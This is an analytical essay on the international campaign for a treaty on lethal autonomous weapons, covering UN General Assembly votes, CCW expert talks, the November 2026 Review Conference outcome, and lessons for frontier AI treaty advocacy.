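The difference comes largely from what each text regulates. A large cluster of chips stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors can find and visit it. The weapons campaign's text would regulate how a soldier uses a weapon in a particular attack, where no inspector will be present. But the campaign could have said more about records. An army could log what a weapon detected and why it fired, so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. Governments included a version of this in their July draft, which asked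 for weapons to be traceable and explainable, but removed it in September.

### What early publication achieved

Governments that disagree about a treaty now discuss autonomous weapons in largely the same terms. On 3 September 2026 the Swiss delegate judged the revised draft partly by whether it kept the "two-tier approach". The American delegate used the same tests and said the draft combined prohibitions with regulation well, although his government was about to help weaken the draft.

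It is hard to say how much of this the campaign caused. Docherty's outline drew on what states were already discussing, and the Red Cross, which had more authority among diplomats, proposed a similar structure two years later. The campaign probably helped most by keeping a complete proposal in circulation during years when governments had none.

Having a text also made it easier for governments to commit, because a cautious foreign ministry can more easily endorse a document it has read than a treaty nobody has outlined. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* notes that the 42 states Brazil spoke for in 2025 included fourteen NATO members. By September 2026, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties supported negotiations.

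None of this produced a mandate, because Russia blocked formal negotiations in November, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The parties' agreement on the elements was a poor predictor of their next steps, because some had agreed only on condition that the text would not lead to a binding instrument. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work was neither a step towards such an instrument nor the basis for one. Russia also welcomed the report, but later that month its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

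Early publication also had a drawback. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots urged governments to negotiate from a text that lacked one of the campaign's main demands, a ban on weapons that target people, and to add the ban during negotiations. This was reasonable if negotiations were about to start, but they did not start. The campaign has now publicly accepted a starting point without the ban, and governments have since weakened the text further.

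Frontier AI campaigners could expect some of the same benefits. Writing a shared outline would be useful even before any diplomat read it, since the four campaigns would have to agree on what they are asking for. But Stop Killer Robots could present its ideas to an expert group that met for ten days a year and had instructions to produce a text. No group of diplomats has the job of reading MIRI's draft, though it is more complete than anything the weapons campaign has published.

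Diplomats can weaken "meaningful human control" one word at a time, but anyone would notice if they changed the 10²⁴ threshold in MIRI's draft to 10²⁶. But a minister who thinks the draft's 16-chip limit is absurd may stop reading there. MIRI notes that such details might not belong in the treaty itself, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of nuclear inspections to separate agreements. Campaigners could therefore publish a few pages of elements for ministers and keep the thresholds in a technical annex that they update every year.

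Advocates should also decide in advance which deletions would make them withdraw their support. For a treaty that caps computation, one of these should be the removal of the agency's power to lower the cap. A government could accept a cap of 10²⁴ operations but insist that it never change. It would appear to have agreed to nearly everything, but within a few years the cap would permit most of what it was meant to prevent.

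## Winning votes in the UN General Assembly

A single government can block a proposal in the CCW talks in Geneva, but not in the General Assembly, where it can only vote against it. The Assembly also includes more than sixty countries that never joined the CCW and so have no say in CCW decisions. Its resolutions are not binding, and Stop Killer Robots worked mainly in Geneva for nearly a decade before putting much effort into New York. The campaign came to want a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none", in the words of its *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

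The General Assembly also suited the campaign's arguments, because governments can discuss human rights, ethics and policing more easily there than in the CCW, where experts spend most of their time on the laws of war.

The campaign's first success in the General Assembly was a joint statement that 70 states delivered in 2022. A statement needs no vote and has no practical effect. The following year, Austria proposed a resolution.

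### How a draft becomes a resolution

A government that wants a resolution writes a draft and discusses it with other delegations, often changing the wording to gain support. It then submits the draft to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, which meets in October and early November and includes every UN member. Other governments can co-sponsor the draft to show stronger support than a vote alone. Before the committee votes on the whole text, any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, so a government can reject that paragraph and still support the rest.

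The drafts the committee has approved become resolutions only after the full Assembly, or plenary, votes on them again, usually in December. In December 2025, according to the United Nations, the plenary dealt with 63 texts from the First Committee and took recorded votes on 49 of them. A small country may have one diplomat to follow all of these texts.

### 2023: a request for a report

The first resolution had 43 sponsors, including Austria, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). It stressed an "urgent need" to address the problem but did not call for negotiations. Its main request was for the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons and report back within a year. It also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session.

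Governments from several regions had developed the text together in consultations in Geneva and New York. The regional conferences earlier that year had given many of them a reason to work out a position. In October, weeks before the vote, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law. But the resolution's modest request probably won as many votes as any of these efforts, because governments unsure about a treaty had no reason to oppose a report.

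On 1 November 2023 the First Committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and those abstaining included China, Iran, Israel and North Korea, according to the *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The committee had first taken eleven separate votes on parts of the text. According to the United Nations record, Russia's delegate, Belousov, announced that his country would vote against paragraphs 3 and 4 as well as the whole draft. Paragraph 3 invited the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies to contribute to the report, and paragraph 4 put the subject on the next year's agenda.

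The Secretary-General's report appeared in the summer of 2024. It summarised governments' submissions and reproduced them in an annex, along with those of the campaign and other organisations. In it, Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The report could not oblige anyone to act, but it gave campaigners a public record of each government's position. It also gave Austria a reason to ask for a meeting, because the Assembly had requested the report and now needed somewhere to discuss it.

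### 2024: two days in New York

The second resolution created that meeting, two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025. All UN members could attend, as could the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies. To reassure governments that preferred Geneva, the sponsors wrote that the talks would take place "in full complementarity with" the work of the CCW's expert group. The committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 13 abstentions.

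The sponsors had wanted a broader resolution. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few "highly-militarised states", which it did not name, had demanded changes that greatly reduced its scope. Austria could easily have won the vote without those states. It presumably gave way because they can block a treaty in Geneva, so their support in New York matters more than another small country's. Military powers can therefore weaken an Assembly resolution, even without a veto, when its sponsors want their support.

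Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025. They were the first UN talks on autonomous weapons open to every member state, and the agenda had room for questions about ethics and human rights that get little time in Geneva. But 166 states had voted for the resolution that set up the talks, 70 more than attended. Nearly every government has a mission in New York, so attending would have required little travel. Some missions are very small and have to choose between meetings, but the gap suggests that many governments did not treat autonomous weapons as a priority.

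### 2025: back to Geneva

The campaign hoped for more talks of this kind, but the 2025 resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying when, where or in what form, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports. Nobody was therefore instructed to organise a second round of consultations, and none took place in 2026.

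The sponsors had decided to rely on the CCW. Its expert group was due to finish in 2026, just before the Review Conference, and rival talks might have given reluctant governments an excuse to wait. The resolution called on CCW parties to complete their treaty elements "with a view to future negotiation". This was the closest the Assembly had come to asking for a treaty, but it addressed the request to a body where Russia could block it.

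Other wording became more cautious. In 2024 the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations. In 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them, and added his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". The change was partly realistic, because governments that had not started negotiating by November 2025 were unlikely to finish within a year.

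The campaign lost its own meeting in 2026, the year it most needed one, but the Assembly did mandate talks on the broader subject of AI in the military domain. The Dutch resolution on that subject had no treaty proposal attached. It proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and had 63 co-sponsors when the committee voted on it. The Dutch delegate said that its supporters did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to an automatic UN transcript. Governments and campaigners met from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the meeting the first such gathering under UN auspices.

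### 2026: a vote before the Review Conference

In 2026, the campaign's allies used New York mainly to press states to act in Geneva. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a September forum in New York that six governments co-sponsored with the institute, the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials at the forum asked states to start negotiating a treaty at the Review Conference in November.

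On 29 October the First Committee approved its fourth resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Three weeks later the Review Conference ended without a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

### What the totals measure

The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order. For 2026 it gives only the committee's votes in favour. The sponsors are those that Stop Killer Robots listed when the committee voted, and governments can add their names later.

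| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | Sponsors | Of which NATO members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 43 | 15 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 27 | 3 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 31 | 1 |
| 2026 | | 163 in favour | | | |

Yes votes in the plenary rose by 14 between 2023 and 2024, but the number of states taking part also rose, from 167 in a vote held shortly before Christmas 2023 to 184 in 2024. As a share of the states taking part, support fell slightly, from 91% to 90%, and it stayed between 90% and 93% in all six votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the figures as a rise in support.

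Attendance also explains most of the difference between committee and plenary. The five extra votes in favour in December 2024 came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Votes against stayed at three and abstentions rose by two, so there is no sign that anyone changed sides. Other texts follow the same pattern. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, recorded that a 2024 resolution on preventing an arms race in space gained six votes in favour between committee and plenary, while votes against stayed at 50 and abstentions at 8.

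The vote totals held steady, but the resolution lost most of its NATO sponsors. Fifteen NATO members sponsored the first resolution, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, and by 2025 only Belgium remained. Fourteen NATO members supported negotiations in the joint statement that Brazil read out in Geneva that September, so the former sponsors had not turned against a treaty. They may have preferred to work through the CCW, or may not have wanted to lead on a proposal the United States disliked.

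### The United States changes its vote

The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2024. In November 2025, ten months into Donald Trump's second term, it and Russia were among the five countries that voted against the resolution in committee. It also reversed its position on the Dutch resolution on military AI, which it supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

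The 2025 text mentioned future negotiation, which the United States may have disliked. But the US government had also changed its view of the UN's role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. After that, Austria probably could not have written a useful resolution that Washington would support. The sponsors had kept their requests modest for three years, partly to keep the support of the military powers, but they still lost the support of the United States, the most important of them.

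The loss hardly affected the result. In the plenary, support rose from 90% to 93% of the states taking part, because abstentions fell from 15 to 7. An American vote counts the same as Grenada's, so a campaign can win in the Assembly without the countries that build the weapons.

### Whether the votes mattered

The best evidence that the votes influenced the Geneva talks comes from November 2023. Later that month, after the first committee vote, the CCW's parties gave their experts the mandate to draw up treaty elements, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Until then the experts had mostly exchanged views. Governments that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, including Russia, now had a reason to show that the talks there could produce something. If the experts had done nothing, more states might have argued for moving the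 talks to New York. The timing does not prove that this is why the parties agreed, since the old mandate was about to end and they had to decide something that month anyway. But the explanation fits Russia's behaviour. Russia voted against every resolution from 2023 to 2025, yet in October 2025 it welcomed the "meaningful work" of the expert group, according to a United Nations automatic transcript.

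A vote also makes governments choose a position. A foreign ministry that has never thought about autonomous weapons has to send its diplomats instructions, and campaigners in that country can then ask the government about its public vote. This matters most for countries outside the CCW, which have few other occasions to take a position.

Governments can support an Assembly resolution for years without changing anything else. In October 2025, the First Committee approved Egypt's annual call for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East by 171 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). That majority was larger than any resolution on autonomous weapons has received, but the zone still does not exist. Reaching Critical Will, which supports a treaty on autonomous weapons and has followed the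 committee for years, calls the committee a "resolution-generating machine" for "repetitive, redundant resolutions".

None of the first three resolutions on autonomous weapons required a government to give up a weapon, pay for anything or start negotiating. Support for negotiations is therefore a better measure of commitment, and it was much lower. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution, but three weeks later fewer than 100 had backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' text rose from 42 to more than 70 in the year to September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign. Votes in the First Committee barely changed in that time. The text became more developed during that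 year, and this probably persuaded more governments than another resolution did.

The votes seem to have been most useful at the start, when they showed that states could take up autonomous weapons outside the CCW in Geneva. They would have kept that influence only if later resolutions had gone further, but each one deferred to the CCW. By 2025, a government that wanted to block a treaty there had little reason to fear the Assembly. The sponsors could have proposed that the Assembly itself open negotiations. That proposal would have won fewer votes, but campaigners would have learned more about which governments were serious from a 110 to 20 result than from another 160 votes for discussion.

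A resolution on military AI can lose many votes if it touches nuclear weapons. In November 2025, on the day it approved the third autonomous weapons resolution, the First Committee also voted on two texts about military AI. The Dutch resolution, which covered the subject in general, passed by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other, on the risks of using AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. It received 51 fewer votes in favor than the Dutch text, and it concerned arsenals that several governments own and many others rely on for protection.

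### UN votes on civilian AI

The Assembly has also begun to deal with non-military AI, at first with little conflict. In August 2025 it agreed without a vote to create two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which publishes a yearly report assessing the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but does not tell governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other organisations that was first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can write rules, and both exclude military uses.

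Agreement weakened when the Assembly had to choose the panel's members. In February 2026 it approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. That was still a clear majority, though more than 70 states did not take part.

The vote on 25 November 2026 was much closer. The Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Only 43% of the states taking part supported it. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development and dealt with support for the panel and the Dialogue (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026), but it did not limit what anyone may build.

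Many objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the second Dialogue.

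The draft probably also lost votes because Russia sponsored it. Russia had opposed resolutions on autonomous weapons in one committee for three years and was now defending the UN's role on AI in another. Among the governments that usually support Austria's resolution, Switzerland voted against the draft, Ireland and New Zealand objected to it, and Mexico supported it but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. A similar text from Austria or Costa Rica might have done better, so the result is weak evidence about what governments think of AI rules.

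A frontier AI treaty would face a problem that the weapons campaign never had. Austria's resolution was the Assembly's first on autonomous weapons, and governments that disliked it could only argue that the issue belonged in the existing Geneva talks. For civilian AI, the UN already has a scientific panel, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a separate digital policy process, and each has governments that want to protect it. A new proposal can lose votes because it overlaps with one of them. A treaty on superintelligence would be even harder to assign to a committee. Its supporters see a threat to international security, which is the First Committee's subject, but the systems are commercial products that governments in the Second Committee discuss as a means of development.

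Developing countries may also have different interests in the two treaties. Most were never going to build swarms of autonomous drones, so they would give up nothing under a ban, and many feared being attacked with such weapons. But they do want AI for their hospitals, schools and businesses. In the November debate, Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI as well as in setting its rules. A government with that aim could see a cap on training as a way for rich countries to keep their lead.

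Frontier AI campaigners can argue that a country with no AI industry would share the danger from a superintelligent system built by an American or Chinese company, but would have no say over whether it was built. A similar argument led many members of the Non-Aligned Movement to support a ban on autonomous weapons. But the argument works for frontier AI only if the proposal makes clear that it would not restrict ordinary AI. A resolution on superintelligence might therefore attract more votes than one on frontier AI generally, especially if it also promised help with using the systems that remained legal.

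The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines hoped for an Assembly resolution that would invite states to negotiate by the end of 2026. Austria and its partners did not seek an invitation to negotiate in any of their first three resolutions on autonomous weapons, even after a decade of talks and with 70 states already on record. A first resolution on superintelligence could instead ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on whether and how to limit it, and put the subject on the following year's agenda. Campaigners would need a sponsor outside the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. Before the first vote, they should also decide what the second and third resolutions will add, and how many votes they are willing to lose for those additions.

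## The 2026 deadline and the consensus rule

Campaigners took the 2026 deadline from António Guterres. In July 2023, his policy paper on how the UN should deal with war, *A New Agenda for Peace*, recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross, jointly appealed to governments to launch negotiations and finish them by 2026. None of the General Assembly's resolutions set a date for a treaty.

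Over the next three years the target became easier to meet. Article 36 wrote in 2025 that the two had called on states to "negotiate a legal instrument" by 2026, which could mean starting or finishing. In November 2026, ABC News wrote in the same article both that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year and that he had set a deadline for launching negotiations. The Assembly had already switched from "conclude" to "commence" in its 2025 resolution. Guterres also asked for less. In a video message to the Review Conference, he urged delegates to move towards negotiating a treaty, according to Global Issues' *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

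Finishing by 2026 became almost impossible within weeks of the joint appeal. In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave their experts a new mandate that ran until the end of 2026 and did not allow them to negotiate. Article 36 concluded that negotiations in the CCW would probably not start before 2027. A treaty by 2026 would have had to come from another forum, but the governments that wanted one kept working mainly in Geneva.

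### The experts' mandate

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW in 2014, informally at first and from 2017 in the Group of Governmental Experts. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) describes how slowly the group's task grew. The parties did not ask it for a specific product until November 2019, when they requested "aspects of the normative and operational framework" and adopted eleven guiding principles. Germany's foreign ministry called the principles "politically binding", while the campaign complained that diplomacy was moving very slowly.

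The 2023 mandate went further and required the experts to "formulate, by consensus" the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The parties included wording for supporters of each. According to the United Nations agenda, the experts had to take into account "the example of existing Protocols" in the CCW, which are binding, but they could also propose "other possible measures".

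This compromise got the experts to start writing, but it postponed the main disagreement until the mandate ran out, just as the Review Conference met. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) called the end of 2026 a "critical juncture" because states would have to decide whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing talks.

The experts had only about thirty days, ten a year, to outline rules for a whole class of weapons. The parties spent even less time on the subject. They cut their 2025 annual meeting from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will recorded. They used the meeting to set the dates of the experts' 2026 sessions and settle other administrative matters.

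### The last expert session

The experts' final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On its last day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that anything less would undo twelve years of progress. The group had not finished by that evening. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on its last day. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

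By then American and Russian diplomats had removed the safeguards on predictability, ethics and human review of targets, behind closed doors with the cameras off. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Washington Post*, adds that each country had about ten lawyers there, nearly twice the diplomatic presence of other delegations. The changes came so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to follow them.

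The size of the delegations mattered because of the consensus rule. Formally, Austria had the same veto as the United States and could have refused any deletion. But a refusal might have left the group with no report, and Austria needed one to ask for negotiations in November. Russia and the United States could manage without a report, and a veto is most useful to governments that do not mind if the meeting fails.

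The United States also had a practical reason to oppose a rule on human review. According to the *Washington Post*, American forces had used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. People could still have checked them all, but a binding duty to do so would have affected how the Pentagon was already fighting.

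Human Rights Watch said that governments had "significantly watered down" the report but that progress was still possible in November. Burkhalter, in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, instead stressed that all 128 parties had agreed on a definition and some basic principles. Both descriptions are accurate. The definition was a gain, since governments had argued about it for more than a decade, but it does not restrict anyone.

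### Russia blocks the agenda

The Review Conference was due to open on Monday 16 November. The dispute began the previous Thursday, at the first of two routine CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and explosives left behind after wars. Russia would not accept the agenda, the rules of procedure or the timetable unless the parties restricted when observers could speak. Both meetings ended without an agreed agenda.

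The demand was aimed at the European Union, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers to speak in one slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained about a speech, the whole slot would end.

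The EU's 27 members, all CCW parties, were never likely to agree to the conditions, which Ireland called "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Britain and the United States also objected, so the United States was not working with Russia on everything.

In many international bodies, governments can settle such a dispute by majority vote, but the CCW has no procedure for this. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus there has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Seeking consensus once meant trying hard to get everyone to agree, but now one government can stop a meeting from starting.

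On Monday Russia objected to the Review Conference's agenda too. The delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whom Global Issues quotes. They got around the veto by talking informally all week, and observers had to stay outside. Rauf also criticises the EU, saying many delegations consider it disruptive and hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza.

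This dispute hurt the campaign, even though it had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots had spent years preparing to comment on drafts line by line, but its experts were not in the room when the wording changed in November.

### The competing proposals

Governments had several mandates to choose from. Austria, Brazil and their five co-sponsors wanted negotiators to produce a draft protocol in 2027. A committee chair had already suggested a slower version, with a binding protocol by 2028. On the first day the United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

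Pakistan told the conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". A clear majority initially supported the 2028 proposal, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The campaign announced halfway through the week that 98 states favoured a legally binding instrument.

Russia was the most stubborn opponent of binding rules, but Stanciuc reports that, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them. Among the governments seeking a compromise, France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Both countries had said a year earlier that they were ready to negotiate, but they evidently had not decided that the result must be a treaty.

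Nobody can tell how many of these governments would have used a veto, because Russia objected first and most firmly, so the others did not have to. If Russia had given way, the United States or Israel might have blocked the same text.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold gives the most detailed account of the final two days. His newsletter is published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account favours the treaty's supporters, but other reports confirm its main points. The wording changed as follows.

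| When | What governments would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
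| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

On Thursday the alternatives were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. Another passage suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Løvold writes that the "framework protocol" that appeared on Friday puzzled nearly everyone, because the CCW is itself a framework treaty with protocols under it.

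On Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up one point after another. For a while they kept a "presumption" that the instrument would be a protocol, then dropped that too. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true, but it was also convenient, because other delegates could not argue with someone who had no authority to change position.

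Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. All four had sponsored the proposal for a one-year negotiation. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, the negotiators announced that the experts would work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and that a later CCW meeting could decide what kind.

Dropping "protocol" and keeping "by consensus" probably weakened the Geneva mandate more than changing "negotiate" to "elaborate", although the campaign attached great importance to the change of verb. Mandates to "elaborate" have led to treaties before. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. Unlike the Geneva mandate, however, that one specified a convention and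 let the committee decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed.

### How support shrank

The campaign could cite very different figures for its support that autumn.

| What governments did | How many | Which governments could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the Assembly resolution, October 2026 | 163 | 193 UN members |
| Supported a legally binding instrument, November 2026 | 98 | States, possibly including some outside the CCW |
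| Said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, by August 2026 | More than 70, including 66 CCW parties | States inside and outside the CCW |
| Supported a one-year deadline, November 2026 | About a dozen | CCW parties |
| Proposed the negotiating mandate, October 2026 | 7 | CCW parties |

The August figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026). The rows cover different groups, so the difference between two rows does not show how many governments changed their minds. There are also always fewer sponsors than supporters, because a government may vote for a proposal that it does not want to defend in public. More countries than the seven sponsors may therefore have wanted negotiations.

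Still, each step down the table required more of a government. Supporting a binding instrument meant accepting in principle that there should be new law, and many of the 163 had not gone that far. A one-year deadline would have required a foreign ministry to send lawyers to Geneva in 2027 and start settling its position on particular weapons. To judge how serious a government is, campaigners should therefore ask whether it supports a deadline as well as a treaty.

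The campaign had tripled its support, but these numbers could not decide the outcome. Each additional supporter brings a proposal closer to passing under majority rule, but under consensus the result depends on the least willing government, so 98 supporters are no better than 30 if Russia still objects. Growing support can isolate an opponent, which some governments dislike. But Russia had already been isolated over Ukraine for years, and on autonomous weapons it was joined by the United States and several American allies.

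### A significant achievement or a watered-down mandate

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, given what Guterres had hoped for. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that governments had merely postponed the problem for two years. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

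Nakamitsu has a case. The experts were asked to consider possible measures in 2021 and to formulate elements in 2023. They now have to produce an instrument, and they have an end date. A diplomat at the talks said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility", according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference had seemed likely to collapse on its first day, and some negotiators told NPR that the deal at least showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

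But Nakamitsu is responsible for keeping those talks going, so she was bound to value an agreement that continued them. The campaign wanted a treaty, and by that standard the result was poor. The new mandate, like the old one, leaves open whether the rules will be binding, and the governments that refused to settle this in November can refuse again in 2028. The campaign's verdict is closer to the truth, although Max Tegmark's phrase "empty agreement" goes too far, because supporters can now present full draft articles and make opponents say which ones they reject.

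### What the opponents argue

The governments that resisted a treaty had a veto, but they also made legal arguments. The United States, Russia and Israel say that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia told the experts in 2019 that "faithful implementation" of existing rules would deal with the concerns. Under those rules, an army may not use any weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever its technology, and a commander remains responsible for every attack. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, says much the same about commanders' responsibility, although she wants a treaty.

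This argument is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. Many of the attacks they fear would already be crimes, and a government willing to break the laws of war will not obey a new protocol. But the existing rules do not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets, or over how large an area. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about this, and commanders need an answer before they launch. The opponents also weakened their own case in September. If the law already requires a weapon to be predictable and reliable, they had little reason to resist writing this down. They could answer that judges and rivals might use a new text to hold them to a stricter standard, but that is an objection to making the law clearer.

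The lack of a definition was another long-standing objection. Sauer writes that the first two or three years of talks were confused about what counted as an autonomous weapon, and that some states cited the missing definition to justify going slowly. Some also tried to classify ships' guns and similar defences as "automatic" so that no rule would affect them. Sauer thinks the search for a definition was mistaken from the start, because autonomy is a function and not a type of weapon.

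This objection is much weaker since the parties agreed on a definition in September 2026. Hard cases remain, such as a weapon sent against a formation that people have already identified. Negotiators are the right people to settle these, and they often settle definitions late in the process.

Opponents also argue that autonomy could make weapons more precise. The United States made this case to the experts in 2018, with examples including munitions that switch themselves off if they miss. Any government that wants fewer civilian deaths should take this possibility seriously. Nobody proposed a treaty banning every use of autonomy, which would be a mistake. The two-tier approach would leave room for accurate weapons used against tanks or missiles, and a duty to test for reliability would favour the systems the Americans describe. The argument is stronger against the campaign's proposed ban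 on weapons that target people, because that ban would apply however accurate the weapons became.

The fear that rivals will cheat is the most difficult objection to answer. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles. Inspectors could not count autonomous weapons this way, because they cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. A government that complied might therefore lose a battle to one that cheated.

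States do accept some rules that nobody can check, such as the protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspections. But armies had little to gain by blinding people, so they had little reason to cheat. Autonomous weapons are worth much more to them. The more useful a weapon is, the more a government will want proof that others have given it up. The treaty's supporters have not explained how they would provide that proof, though they can fairly reply that refusing to negotiate will not produce a way to do so either.

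Supporters also warn that delay will let the technology spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or build, even for criminals. Opponents can cite the same fact against a treaty, since criminals will not join one. A treaty that stopped governments from mass-producing and selling the weapons would still help, but by September the experts' text no longer covered manufacture or transfer.

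### Deadlines for frontier AI

The Global Call for AI Red Lines sets the same 2026 deadline as Guterres, and it is equally unclear whether governments are supposed to reach an agreement by then or only start negotiating one. By early December they had done neither.

On 23 November 2026, two days after the Geneva talks ended, Guterres also set a new deadline. He called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He leaves office at the end of December, so nearly eleven of the twelve months will fall under his successor, who may have other priorities.

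"Framework" is also a much looser word than "legally binding instrument". It could mean a treaty, but a declaration of principles with an advisory panel might also qualify. Governments are therefore more likely to meet this deadline, but meeting it would be weaker evidence of progress. The weapons target was at least specific enough for everyone to see that governments had missed it.

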